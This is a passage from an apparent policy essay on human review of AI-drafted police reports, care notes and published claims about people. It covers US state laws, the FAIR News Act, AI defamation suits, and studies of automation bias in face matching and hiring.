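| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content | A fixed sentence about the use of AI, and the name of every AI program used |
| Officer's statement | The author has read and reviewed the record for accuracy | The officer has reviewed the contents, and the facts are true and correct |
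| First draft | No rule | The agency keeps it for as long as it keeps the report |
| Audit trail | No rule | The agency records who used AI and which recordings went into the report |

Both laws require a limited form of prior review, because an officer must state that she has checked the report before it becomes official. Neither requires her to watch the recording or spend a minimum amount of time checking the report.

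An officer in Utah certifies that she read and reviewed the report, while an officer in California also vouches for its contents. If Ruiz reads the draft attentively but misses the false confession, her certification would be true in Utah and false in California. California's wording is more reasonably read as a guarantee that the neighbour told her the story than as a guarantee that the story is true, since she has no way to verify it.

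The larger advantage of California's law is that other people can test the officer's statement. The law requires agencies to keep the first draft, which it defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so the software's mistakes are not attributed to Ruiz, provided that she corrects them. The law does not itself give Daniel a right to see the draft, so his lawyer would have to rely on other rules about evidence.

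Utah's law is broader in one respect. It covers any law enforcement record made partly with generative AI, whereas California's covers reports that software drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. If an officer typed her notes into an ordinary chatbot to draft a report, the report would clearly fall under Utah's law and less clearly under California's.

When California was debating its bill, EFF wrote that Draft One could not comply with it. Axon has since changed the product. Its guide, revised in May 2026, describes a setting that keeps the original draft. The setting was announced for December 2025, and the guide cites new legislation as the reason for it. The guide also describes a department-wide report on Draft One use, which EFF had looked for but not found.

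The new setting is off by default. When a department turns it on, the system saves the software's first draft but no intermediate versions. A department can also have the system delete drafts when it deletes the related footage, but a department that keeps reports longer than footage must leave that option off to comply in California. If someone redacts part of a narrative under a partial seal, the system deletes the entire original draft, so a department that needs to keep the draft must download a copy first.

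Axon is also developing software that compares a department's drafts with its finished reports to learn the department's preferred style. According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, it will keep only style rules that appear in more than 60% of the pairs of drafts and reports, and delete temporary copies within six hours. So comparing drafts with final reports in bulk is clearly feasible. If the feature works, officers will also make many fewer stylistic edits, so a larger share of their edits should concern facts. That would make the comparisons easier for auditors to interpret, but it would be harder for officers to reach a minimum percentage of changed words.

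The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by requiring police agencies to publish which safeguards they used, including planted errors and minimum edits, and whether employees could turn them off. The state senate passed the bill by 28 votes to none, but the House did not pass it, and the Senate filed it away on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's record.

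SmarterArticles reports that in August 2026, Wyoming had no law specifically requiring police to disclose the use of AI in drafting reports or to keep the original drafts, although at least three police departments there were testing AI drafting tools. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse any police narrative that an officer produced with AI assistance. In a memo quoted by EFF, they acknowledge that the tools may become reliable enough in the near future.

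### Social workers and their notes

There is less legislation on care records, though British councils have adopted drafting tools quickly. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one transcription tool in 2025. Imogen Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers spoke to a small sample of social workers and of people who buy or evaluate the software, across 17 local authorities.

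The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools. They spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support, and many told the researchers that the tools freed them to concentrate on that part of the job. Some wanted only a transcript, while others also had the software write summaries. Some dictated notes between appointments, and some chose not to use it with particular families.

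The time social workers spent checking a transcript or summary varied just as much, from a few minutes to hours. The length of the meetings could explain part of the difference, but Parker writes that it is unclear how much checking the outputs need or how well it works. The social workers were still fully responsible for the result.

They described catching serious errors, from gibberish in place of names to invented reports of suicidal thoughts. An invented suicide risk in Helen's note could lead a doctor to question her about it, or a panel to decide that she can't safely live alone. Her caseworker should recognise it as false at once, since she would almost certainly remember such a conversation. Subtle bias is harder to notice, and Parker says a social worker might well miss persistent gender bias in summaries, the fault that Rickman measured in his paired care records.

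Interviews like these are good evidence that an error can happen and that some workers catch it, but they can't establish how often it happens. A social worker who remembers one false mention of suicide may have filed fifty AI-drafted notes or five thousand. She will also remember a shocking error better than a wrong date, and she can't describe the errors she missed, which matter most for a review rule.

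The interviews also cannot show whether the software writes worse notes than the social workers it helps. Parker accepts that its notes might be as good as those of an overworked social worker, or better. She reports that councils have no detailed information on how the available tools compare for accuracy or bias.

Clinicians have similar stories about AI-written medical notes. A doctor told a California legislative hearing in 2025 about a patient with HIV who had mentioned pine needles in their yard. The software's note described the patient as an intravenous drug user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes this error to a statistical association between HIV and needles. A clinician who remembered the conversation could correct the note in seconds, but another doctor reading it a year later would have no reason to doubt it and might treat the patient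 differently.

One such story gives no error rate either. To get one, a hospital or council could keep the recording, the AI draft and the final note for a sample of visits, and calculate the catch rate as a police auditor would. That would mean storing recordings of very private conversations for longer. Helen might reasonably object, even if the purpose was to protect people like her.

### Whether review makes the process seem fairer

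In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) tested how much human review matters to people who might be affected by these notes. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. About half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment, and a tenth had been through one themselves.

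Each carer read about Alex, who has a chronic illness and trouble getting around. A social worker visits Alex at home for an hour, and Alex becomes tearful during the conversation. The researchers randomly varied how the social worker documents the visit. In one version, the social worker types notes on a laptop. In another, AI software records and summarises the conversation, and the social worker checks the summary and corrects it where necessary. In the last, the social worker uses the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

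The carers then rated the process on nine statements about fairness, with 3 as the midpoint of the scale. The table gives the average ratings.

| Statement about the process | Human notes | AI notes, reviewed | AI notes, not reviewed | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let Alex express themselves | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.027 |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 | 0.091 |
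| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 | 0.091 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 | 0.113 |
| Was designed to understand Alex's situation | 3.87 | 3.69 | 2.95 | 0.100 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 | 0.102 |
| Collected only the necessary information | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 0.008 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 | 0.105 |
| Was impartial | 3.94 | 3.79 | 3.21 | 0.072 |

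The last column, η² (eta squared), is the effect size. It is the share of all the variation in the ratings that the three versions of the story account for:

η² = variation between the groups ÷ total variation

For "treated Alex as a person", the way the social worker took notes explains about 11% of the variation (η²), and differences among the carers explain the rest. By the usual conventions for survey experiments, that is a medium to large effect. η² covers all three groups together, so the gap between reviewed and unreviewed AI notes is easier to interpret. On transparency, that gap is 0.87 points, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

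Unreviewed notes scored significantly lower than reviewed ones on eight of the nine statements. The exception was the statement that the process collected only necessary information. This makes sense because checking a summary doesn't reduce how much the microphone recorded.

Reviewed AI notes did about as well as human notes on six statements. (The article's text has five, but its list and table have six.) They did worse on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only what was necessary. Review seems to address people's doubts about whether the record is right more than their discomfort at being recorded.

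The wording of the stories probably enlarged the effect. Carers in the reviewed group read that the social worker had made sure the summary was accurate, so they were judging a review that worked. Those in the unreviewed group read that nobody had compared the summary with the recording, which makes the social worker sound careless. Few councils would describe their own process to Helen that way. Meers and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not representative. The carers were also judging a stranger's assessment.

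More importantly, the experiment measured whether the process seemed fair, not whether the notes were accurate. Helen would probably trust a council that told her a social worker had reviewed her note, even if the social worker had only glanced at it for ten seconds. The public's strong preference for review is a reason to provide it, but it also gives councils a motive to advertise cursory reviews.

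In written comments, many carers asked for the person being assessed to receive the summary and have a chance to correct it, in addition to the social worker's check. Helen was also at the visit, so if she reads in the draft that a neighbour does her shopping, she can tell the caseworker that the neighbour moved away in March.

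## Published claims about named people

Unlike the caseworker who checks Helen's note, the organisations that publish claims about her have usually never met her. Whether they can check those claims before publication depends largely on when the software writes them.

A local newspaper might publish thirty articles a day, so an editor can read every sentence before it goes out. If an AI-drafted article says that Dr Helen Marsh lost her medical licence, the editor can hold it overnight and call the medical register in the morning, and few readers will notice the delay.

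When a search engine uses AI to answer questions about people, it writes each answer only after someone asks, so reviewers have nothing to check beforehand. A man who searches for his neighbour Helen expects an answer within seconds, but he might wait until the next day if a reviewer had to find out whether she ever lost her licence. The next person who searches for her may get a different answer. A company could have people check stored answers to its most common questions, but that would mostly protect celebrities, because few people ever search for Helen.

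Requiring human review before publication is realistic for publishers, but it would end instant AI answers about people. New York's legislature considered such a requirement for publishers and dropped it. Much of the legal pressure on instant answers comes from defamation suits.

### New York's FAIR News Act

Senator Patricia Fahy introduced the *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (New York State Senate, 2025) in July 2025. The original text covered news content that generative AI had created "in whole or in material part". It required a human worker with authority to "approve, deny, or modify" the system's decisions to review this content before publication. The sponsors called this person a "human employee with editorial control" in *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (New York State Senate, 2026).

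The bill did not define review. An editor could apparently have complied by reading an accusation, finding it plausible and approving it. The EU's exception for reviewed text, by contrast, requires fact-checking. The wording about "decisions" also suits hiring software better than journalism, because a draft article isn't a decision.

| | As introduced, July 2025 | As passed, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
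| Human review before publication | Required | No rule |
| Label for readers | Required if generative AI substantially created the content, unless the content is eligible for copyright registration | The same |
| Telling staff how the newsroom uses AI | Required | No rule |
| Jobs | AI must not lead to dismissals, shorter hours or the transfer of existing duties | No rule |
| Confidential sources | Employers must protect source material that AI can access | No rule |
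| Enforcement | No penalties in the bill | The attorney general can seek a court order and penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one |

The first of two amended versions removed the review duty, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8451B* (2025). The second added penalties, so no Senate version contained both the duty and a penalty for ignoring it.

The Senate passed the final version on 4 June 2026 and the Assembly the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*. *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (Whittaker, 2026) reported votes of 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly.

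Some news reports described the wrong version of the bill. Hoodline's *Albany Targets ‘Robot Reporters’ As New York Moves To Out AI* (2026) said the bill would require a human editor to review AI-generated material before publication. The New York State Senate's final text contains no such rule. Hoodline marks the article as AI-assisted, but a human reporter working from the sponsors' February announcement could easily have made the same mistake.

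The bill still needs Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. It was among 388 bills waiting for her on 4 November, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), and she has until 31 December to decide.

Governor Hochul's recent record suggests she may have doubts about the FAIR News Act. On 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI system to warn users that its output may be inaccurate. In 2024, Meta's AI had invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including two of that bill's sponsors. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports her objection that the bill also covered artistic and expressive content, which might violate free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but its definition of "news media" includes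 entertainment programming, so she could raise a similar objection. She could also sign it in return for changes. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reports that she made such deals on at least five of the 61 bills she acted on in November.

The label may rarely appear even if she signs. Under current US practice, a work generated entirely by AI can't be copyrighted, but a larger human work that includes AI-generated material can. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, concludes that the exemption could cover many stories written with some AI help. In its *NY Legislative Update*, the New York State Broadcasters Association expects little practical effect because nearly all broadcast content is eligible for copyright.

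The exemption also rewards the wrong kind of human work. Suppose one editor spends a day checking an AI-drafted article about Helen, finds every fact correct and changes nothing. Checking isn't authorship, so the article probably still needs a label. Another editor rewrites the article creatively but never checks whether Helen lost her licence. That version may well be eligible for copyright and so need no label, although it is more dangerous to Helen.

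### The unions and the press-freedom groups

The unions supported the original review duty partly because AI makes mistakes and partly because it threatens their members' jobs. Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) collects their arguments. The Communications Workers of America complained that Business Insider had announced mass layoffs of unionised staff while planning to publish AI-produced stories. The Freelancers Union pointed out that most freelancers have none of the protections that some newsrooms have negotiated.

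Many newsrooms already have their own rules on AI. In Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, says that newsrooms "can change them at will" and that nobody can enforce them. This is a fair argument for some outside rule, because a newsroom under financial pressure is most likely to drop its promise of human review just when it has the fewest editors to catch mistakes.

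But the goals of accuracy and job protection could lead to different rules. The most accurate process might need fewer editors, while protecting jobs means keeping an editor whether or not she catches any errors. The bill is unusually open about wanting to protect jobs, citing a strong government interest in "the preservation of human news work". After the legislature removed both the review duty and the job protections, the NewsGuild of New York (2026) still called the bill "an important first step".

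Press-freedom groups oppose even the reduced version. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told Ethics and Journalism that a compulsory label makes news organisations carry the government's preferred message. US law already requires some disclosures in advertising, but it protects editorial speech more strongly. He also worries that a court could halt publication of unlabelled material, and that officials might use this power for political ends. The free-expression group FIRE argues that the bill would let judges and state lawyers supervise how newsrooms use new tools, and fears that outlets will hesitate to criticise the officials who enforce the law.

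Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. He also thinks "substantially" is too vague for a newsroom to know how much AI help is too much. The broadcasters add that a station could break the law with an accurate story, because liability depends on the tools used to produce a story, not on its accuracy. A station could also be liable for a national story it received without knowing AI had written it.

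These objections mostly concern the label. A duty to review would avoid Rottman's main complaint, because it wouldn't make a newspaper print anything. But it would probably make the investigations more intrusive. To prove that nobody reviewed an article, the attorney general would need records of who opened the draft, when, and what they changed. Those records could reveal which stories a newsroom was holding back and who its sources were. If the article was about the attorney general, the risk of abuse would be obvious. The Supreme Court has also held, in a case Calvert cites, that the Constitution protects a newspaper's "editorial control and judgment", which a review duty would regulate.

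The cost would also matter to struggling newsrooms. Purnell (2026) argued in *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Set the Already Struggling Journalism Industry* that compulsory human review and other provisions would overwhelm newsrooms with compliance work. That seems exaggerated for accusations against named people, which a responsible newspaper checks anyway, but more convincing for football scores and weather reports, which the original bill also covered.

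Limiting the review duty to serious claims about identifiable people would address much of the complaint about cost, but not the complaint about officials in newsrooms. Defamation law already gives publishers a reason to check such claims, and courts usually get involved only after someone says a particular story was false.

### Fault when nobody read the sentence

To win a defamation case in the United States, a person generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm (which courts sometimes presume). A private person normally has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the defendant did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and has little to do with spite.

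These rules work well enough for a newspaper that uses AI. If the editor publishes the claim about Helen's licence without calling the register, a jury could easily find the newspaper negligent. The editor can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because the editor chose to publish its output.

Nobody at a search company makes that choice about a particular answer, so lawyers have to look for fault in how the company built its system or in what it did after someone complained.

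In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court considered a false statement about Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights foundation had filed. ChatGPT answered that the foundation was accusing Walters of embezzling its money, but the lawsuit did not involve him. Riehl had access to the complaint and had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors. He soon established that the claim was false and never published it.

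The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. It also held that Walters had not proved negligence, and that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is not negligent in itself. As a public figure, Walters needed evidence of actual malice and had none. He also acknowledged that he had suffered no actual losses.

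Riehl was unusually well equipped to catch the error because he had the source document and a professional habit of checking. In effect, he carried out the prior review himself. Helen's neighbour has neither the document nor the habit. The ruling doesn't settle what happens when a reader believes the answer and acts on it, or when the company has already had a complaint about the same error. It is also a trial court's decision, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

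A prior complaint is central to *Keene v. Google*. James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving life without parole, and later stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. In the series, Keene tries to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison, so the AI-generated statements may have conflated the two men.

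Google argued that its overviews were not statements of fact and pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Chicago, let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he found the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared. The case leaves open whether a notice would protect Google if it did appear. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone who counts as public only in connection with a particular matter, so Keene must prove actual malice.

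Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that it privately apologised for an "unknown error". He alleges that in June 2026 an overview again described him as sentenced to life, and that others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. He denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. No court has found any of these allegations true, and Google had not answered the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported it on 15 October.

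If Keene can prove the complaints, at least one person at Google knew in 2025 that the claim about a life sentence was false. That would help him show actual malice when the claim was repeated in June 2026. It would help less with "kingpin", because someone could know the first claim was false without knowing that a new one, generated more than a year later, was also false. The court hasn't decided how far a complaint about one answer counts as a company's knowledge that a later answer is false.

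In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's chatbot Bard, a predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. He also claims, based on responses he says he got from the chatbot, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. She applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. She did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck, or that a chatbot can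 accurately describe how its makers built it.

*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the theory as a way to prove actual malice. It would help plaintiffs, who could use a chatbot's confession in place of evidence about what anyone at the company intended. But the chatbot could make up its confession, just as it can make up a crime. Internal documents or tests of the model would be much better evidence, and Starbuck may now be able to get some.

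The rulings in Keene and Starbuck only allow those cases to continue, but a German court has held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, June 2026). German law can also be more favourable to the people described, because a court there can order a defendant to stop making a false claim without finding the defendant at fault. Such an order doesn't tell a company how to comply, and a company can usually comply without hiring anyone to read answers.

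### What companies do to avoid being sued

Does the threat of a lawsuit amount to an indirect duty to review? It can for a newspaper. For a search engine, the arithmetic is much less favourable. A company that wants to limit its losses will compare the price of a check with the liability it expects without one:

expected liability per item = chance of a successful claim × cost of that claim

Suppose one in every 500 unchecked accusations in a newspaper leads to a legal claim costing $200,000. The expected liability is then $400 per accusation. Two hours of an editor's time at $50 an hour cost $100, so checking pays for itself if it prevents more than a quarter of the legal claims.

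If one in ten million chatbot answers about named people leads to a claim costing $1 million, the expected liability is ten cents per answer. Having a reviewer who earns $30 an hour spend five minutes on each answer would cost $2.50 per answer. Review would lose the company money even if it caught every error, and answers would no longer be instant.

These figures are invented, and courts could award more. But liability would have to be 25 times higher before a perfect reviewer broke even, and cheaper precautions would become worthwhile long before that. A second model could search each answer for accusations of crime and compare them with the linked sources. The company could also decline to answer questions about crimes by people who aren't well known.

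The actual malice rule may even discourage companies from reviewing answers about public figures. If nobody reads an answer about Keene, nobody at the company knows that it is false, but if a reviewer doubts the answer and approves it anyway, that doubt becomes the best evidence Keene's lawyers have. Courts can partly remedy this by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as a sign of actual malice, but not reading millions of answers one by one is probably too ordinary to count.

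The negligence rule that protects private people creates a better incentive, since a company can be at fault for precautions it never took. But courts require only reasonable precautions. If no competitor has a person check every instant answer, few would call a company unreasonable for not doing so. A court might more readily expect the company to compare an accusation with its source automatically.

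Filters that depend on names are crude. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty in a bribery scandal. The filter prevented ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but also from discussing his work as mayor or anyone else named Brian Hood. Blocking other people with his name is a milder version of TransUnion's problem with people who share a name.

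Refusals can also hide the truth. If a company stops answering questions about crimes whenever someone threatens to sue, a politician who really was convicted can use the same threat as Helen. A newspaper might defend a true story because its reputation depends on it, but a search engine loses very little by leaving out one paragraph. Strong liability would prevent some false accusations and suppress some true ones, and readers couldn't easily tell which had happened.

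Faster correction is a more promising result of liability, especially if courts decide that a complaint can give a company knowledge of an error. The company would then have good reason to investigate Keene's first message properly. But it can't just print a correction, because the system generates each answer anew. It would have to fix the source of the error or block a whole group of related statements. In Keene's case, blocking the words "life sentence" would not have prevented the system from using the word "kingpin".

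The easiest precaution is a warning. Campbell notes that ChatGPT already displays one on screen, whereas the warning for Grok, X's chatbot, is in its terms of service. The court in Walters gave weight to warnings, which is reasonable when the reader, like Riehl, can check the answer. But courts shouldn't let a warning excuse every answer. The neighbour can't tell from a general warning whether the sentence about Helen's licence is wrong, so he may avoid her just in case.

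Walters, Keene and Starbuck all had some public profile before they sued. That made their cases harder to win, but it also made them more likely to hear about the false statements and to find lawyers. Helen would need to prove only negligence. But her neighbour may be the only person who has seen the paragraph, and he may never mention it. If she becomes suspicious and searches for her name, she may get a different answer.

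## Whether reviewers catch the errors

Even when an organisation has time to check what its software wrote about Helen, the check protects her only if the reviewer notices the errors. The argument from error assumes that a competent reviewer would stop many of them. Researchers have studied how well people oversee machines in many fields, and the most relevant studies involve people who check face matches, people who choose job applicants, and clinicians who read AI-written notes.

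The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having information that should raise doubts about it. Suppose a caseworker has heard about Helen's dizzy spells but doesn't add them when the draft of Helen's care note leaves them out. Psychologists call that an error of omission. If the draft says that Helen lives with her son, and the caseworker approves it even though Helen told her that he lives abroad, the caseworker has made an error of commission.

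Checks also fail for other reasons. A hurried caseworker may approve the note after barely looking at it. A manager may read every word but have no recording to compare it with. A reviewer may have the recording, read carefully, and still approve a sentence because she shares the prejudice behind it. If she expects older women's illnesses to be vague, "subsequent health complications" will seem a good description. More time would help the caseworker but not the manager, who needs the recording. Neither would do much for the reviewer, because she thinks the sentence is fine.

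### Green's critique

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that staff can use discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green objects that such policies rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably.

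Some of his examples show people deferring too much to software. Police in London who checked matches from a live face-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Other examples show people making decisions worse by overriding software. American judges often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong advice more.

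He thinks the difficulty is inherent in the job. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Detroit's police arrested a man solely because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Elish's crumple zone explains who gets blamed afterwards, and Green adds that officials may accept such a system in the first place because they expect a human to check it.

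He would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and show that it is trustworthy. If the agency relies on human oversight, it would also need experiments, ideally with members of the public first and then with its own staff, showing that people can check the algorithm and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would have to keep monitoring. Until the agency has such evidence, he thinks everyone should assume that the oversight doesn't work.

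For Helen's council, this would mean testing caseworkers on drafts that contain known errors before it buys the drafting tool.

One reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a caseworker can play the recording and find out whether Helen mentioned her son. Even for predictions, the evidence is mixed. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

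*Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, suggests another reply. It connects human oversight with several kinds of fairness, including accountability and empathy as well as freedom from bias. On that view, a reviewer who misses errors may still be worth having, but only if the reviewer does more than approve drafts. The argument from answerability has the same condition.

A council that tells residents the tool is safe because someone checks the drafts is making a factual claim, and it should have evidence for it. The council might also complain that this burden is one-sided, since nobody makes it prove that caseworkers write accurate notes by themselves, and it may not have the money for experiments. These are fair complaints about cost, but they don't remove the need for evidence, and a supplier could run one good trial for many councils.

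### Checking faces

A face-recognition match is a representation of a person. One might expect reviewers to check these matches well, because they can see both pictures.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested reviewers with real Australian passport photographs. The software compared an applicant's photograph with more than a million others and displayed the eight most similar faces. The reviewer had 18 seconds to decide whether any of them was the applicant. In real life, a match could mean that someone was applying under a second name. Half of the lists contained a match.

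The 24 ordinary passport officers were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for 48 people with no training and 69.1% for seven specialist examiners. The officers did about 60 such checks a day in their normal work, but those with more years of service were no more accurate.

The software didn't tell anyone which face to choose, so automation bias is not the main explanation here. For the adult applicants in a similar test, the two photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average, and most people couldn't tell from them who was who. The software also made the task harder by searching a huge database for lookalikes, so a better search engine may make the human checker's job harder.

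Real frauds are also much rarer than the matches in the test. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about every seven working days. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied what happens when a machine does suggest an answer. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge pairs of faces, and analysed the 343 who had recognised some celebrities correctly. Some volunteers saw the pairs without labels, while the others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. The researchers gave each pair one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were useless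 as evidence.

| Label on the pair | Different people judged the same | Same person correctly matched | Overall accuracy | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% | 0.27 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the mistakes did. To find out why, Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

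d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true matches people accept, F is the share of false matches they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling matches from non-matches. A higher c means they need more similarity before they judge that two faces belong to the same person.

The labels had no clear effect on d′, which was 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference within the margin of error. They did change c. So the volunteers were still looking at the faces, but they accepted less resemblance as a match when the label was "same person". Telling them to pay attention would not address this problem.

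Labels from a human had almost the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement. The second checker under the EU's two-person rule should therefore not see the first checker's answer.

Both experiments are old, and face-recognition software has improved greatly since. Their findings about people probably haven't dated as much.

### Choosing applicants with biased advice

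Experiments on hiring and lending concern decisions, not representations, but they are the best tests of whether people resist a machine's prejudice.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each time, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth had a CV written for a different job. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the degree of bias.

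With three places and two pairs of good candidates, every sensible choice had to favour one group. The table gives the results for the better-paid jobs.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
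| Always favouring white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Never favouring white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted the AI's advice only when its bias was extreme, and then only a little. Even those who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent, particularly when it favoured non-white candidates for these jobs.

On average, the participants had shown no racial preference when they chose alone. They seem to have adopted the software's preference, so reviewers can approve prejudiced outputs without having been prejudiced beforehand. Closer reading would not have revealed a mistake, because any two of the four good candidates were equally suitable and the bias existed only in the pattern of choices.

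In about 15% of trials, participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues removed those trials, so their figures describe people who had read the CVs well enough to avoid him. But the participants were ordinary online volunteers, and nobody had warned them that the advice might be biased.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" system ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they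 had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if they chose an applicant who performed well.

Reviewers were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

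Yet these professionals followed neither system closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias.

The two experiments differ in how much people deferred to AI. One possible reason is that the European participants had stated their own preferences before they saw any advice, while the American participants chose among candidates who gave them little reason to disagree with it. But in both experiments, biased advice shifted people's choices in the direction of the bias. The European professionals ignored good advice about as readily as bad, so frequent disagreement with an AI does not prove that reviewers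 are vigilant.

The hiring results apply to some sentences in Helen's care note more than others. If the draft says she has suicidal thoughts, the caseworker can check that against the recording. Reviewers in hiring have no equivalent, so the caseworker should do much better than these participants did. But if the draft describes a man's needs as "complex" and uses a milder word for Helen's similar needs, the recording won't show which word is right, and each note looks reasonable alone. The hiring results apply quite well to that kind of bias.

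### When the person knows more than the machine

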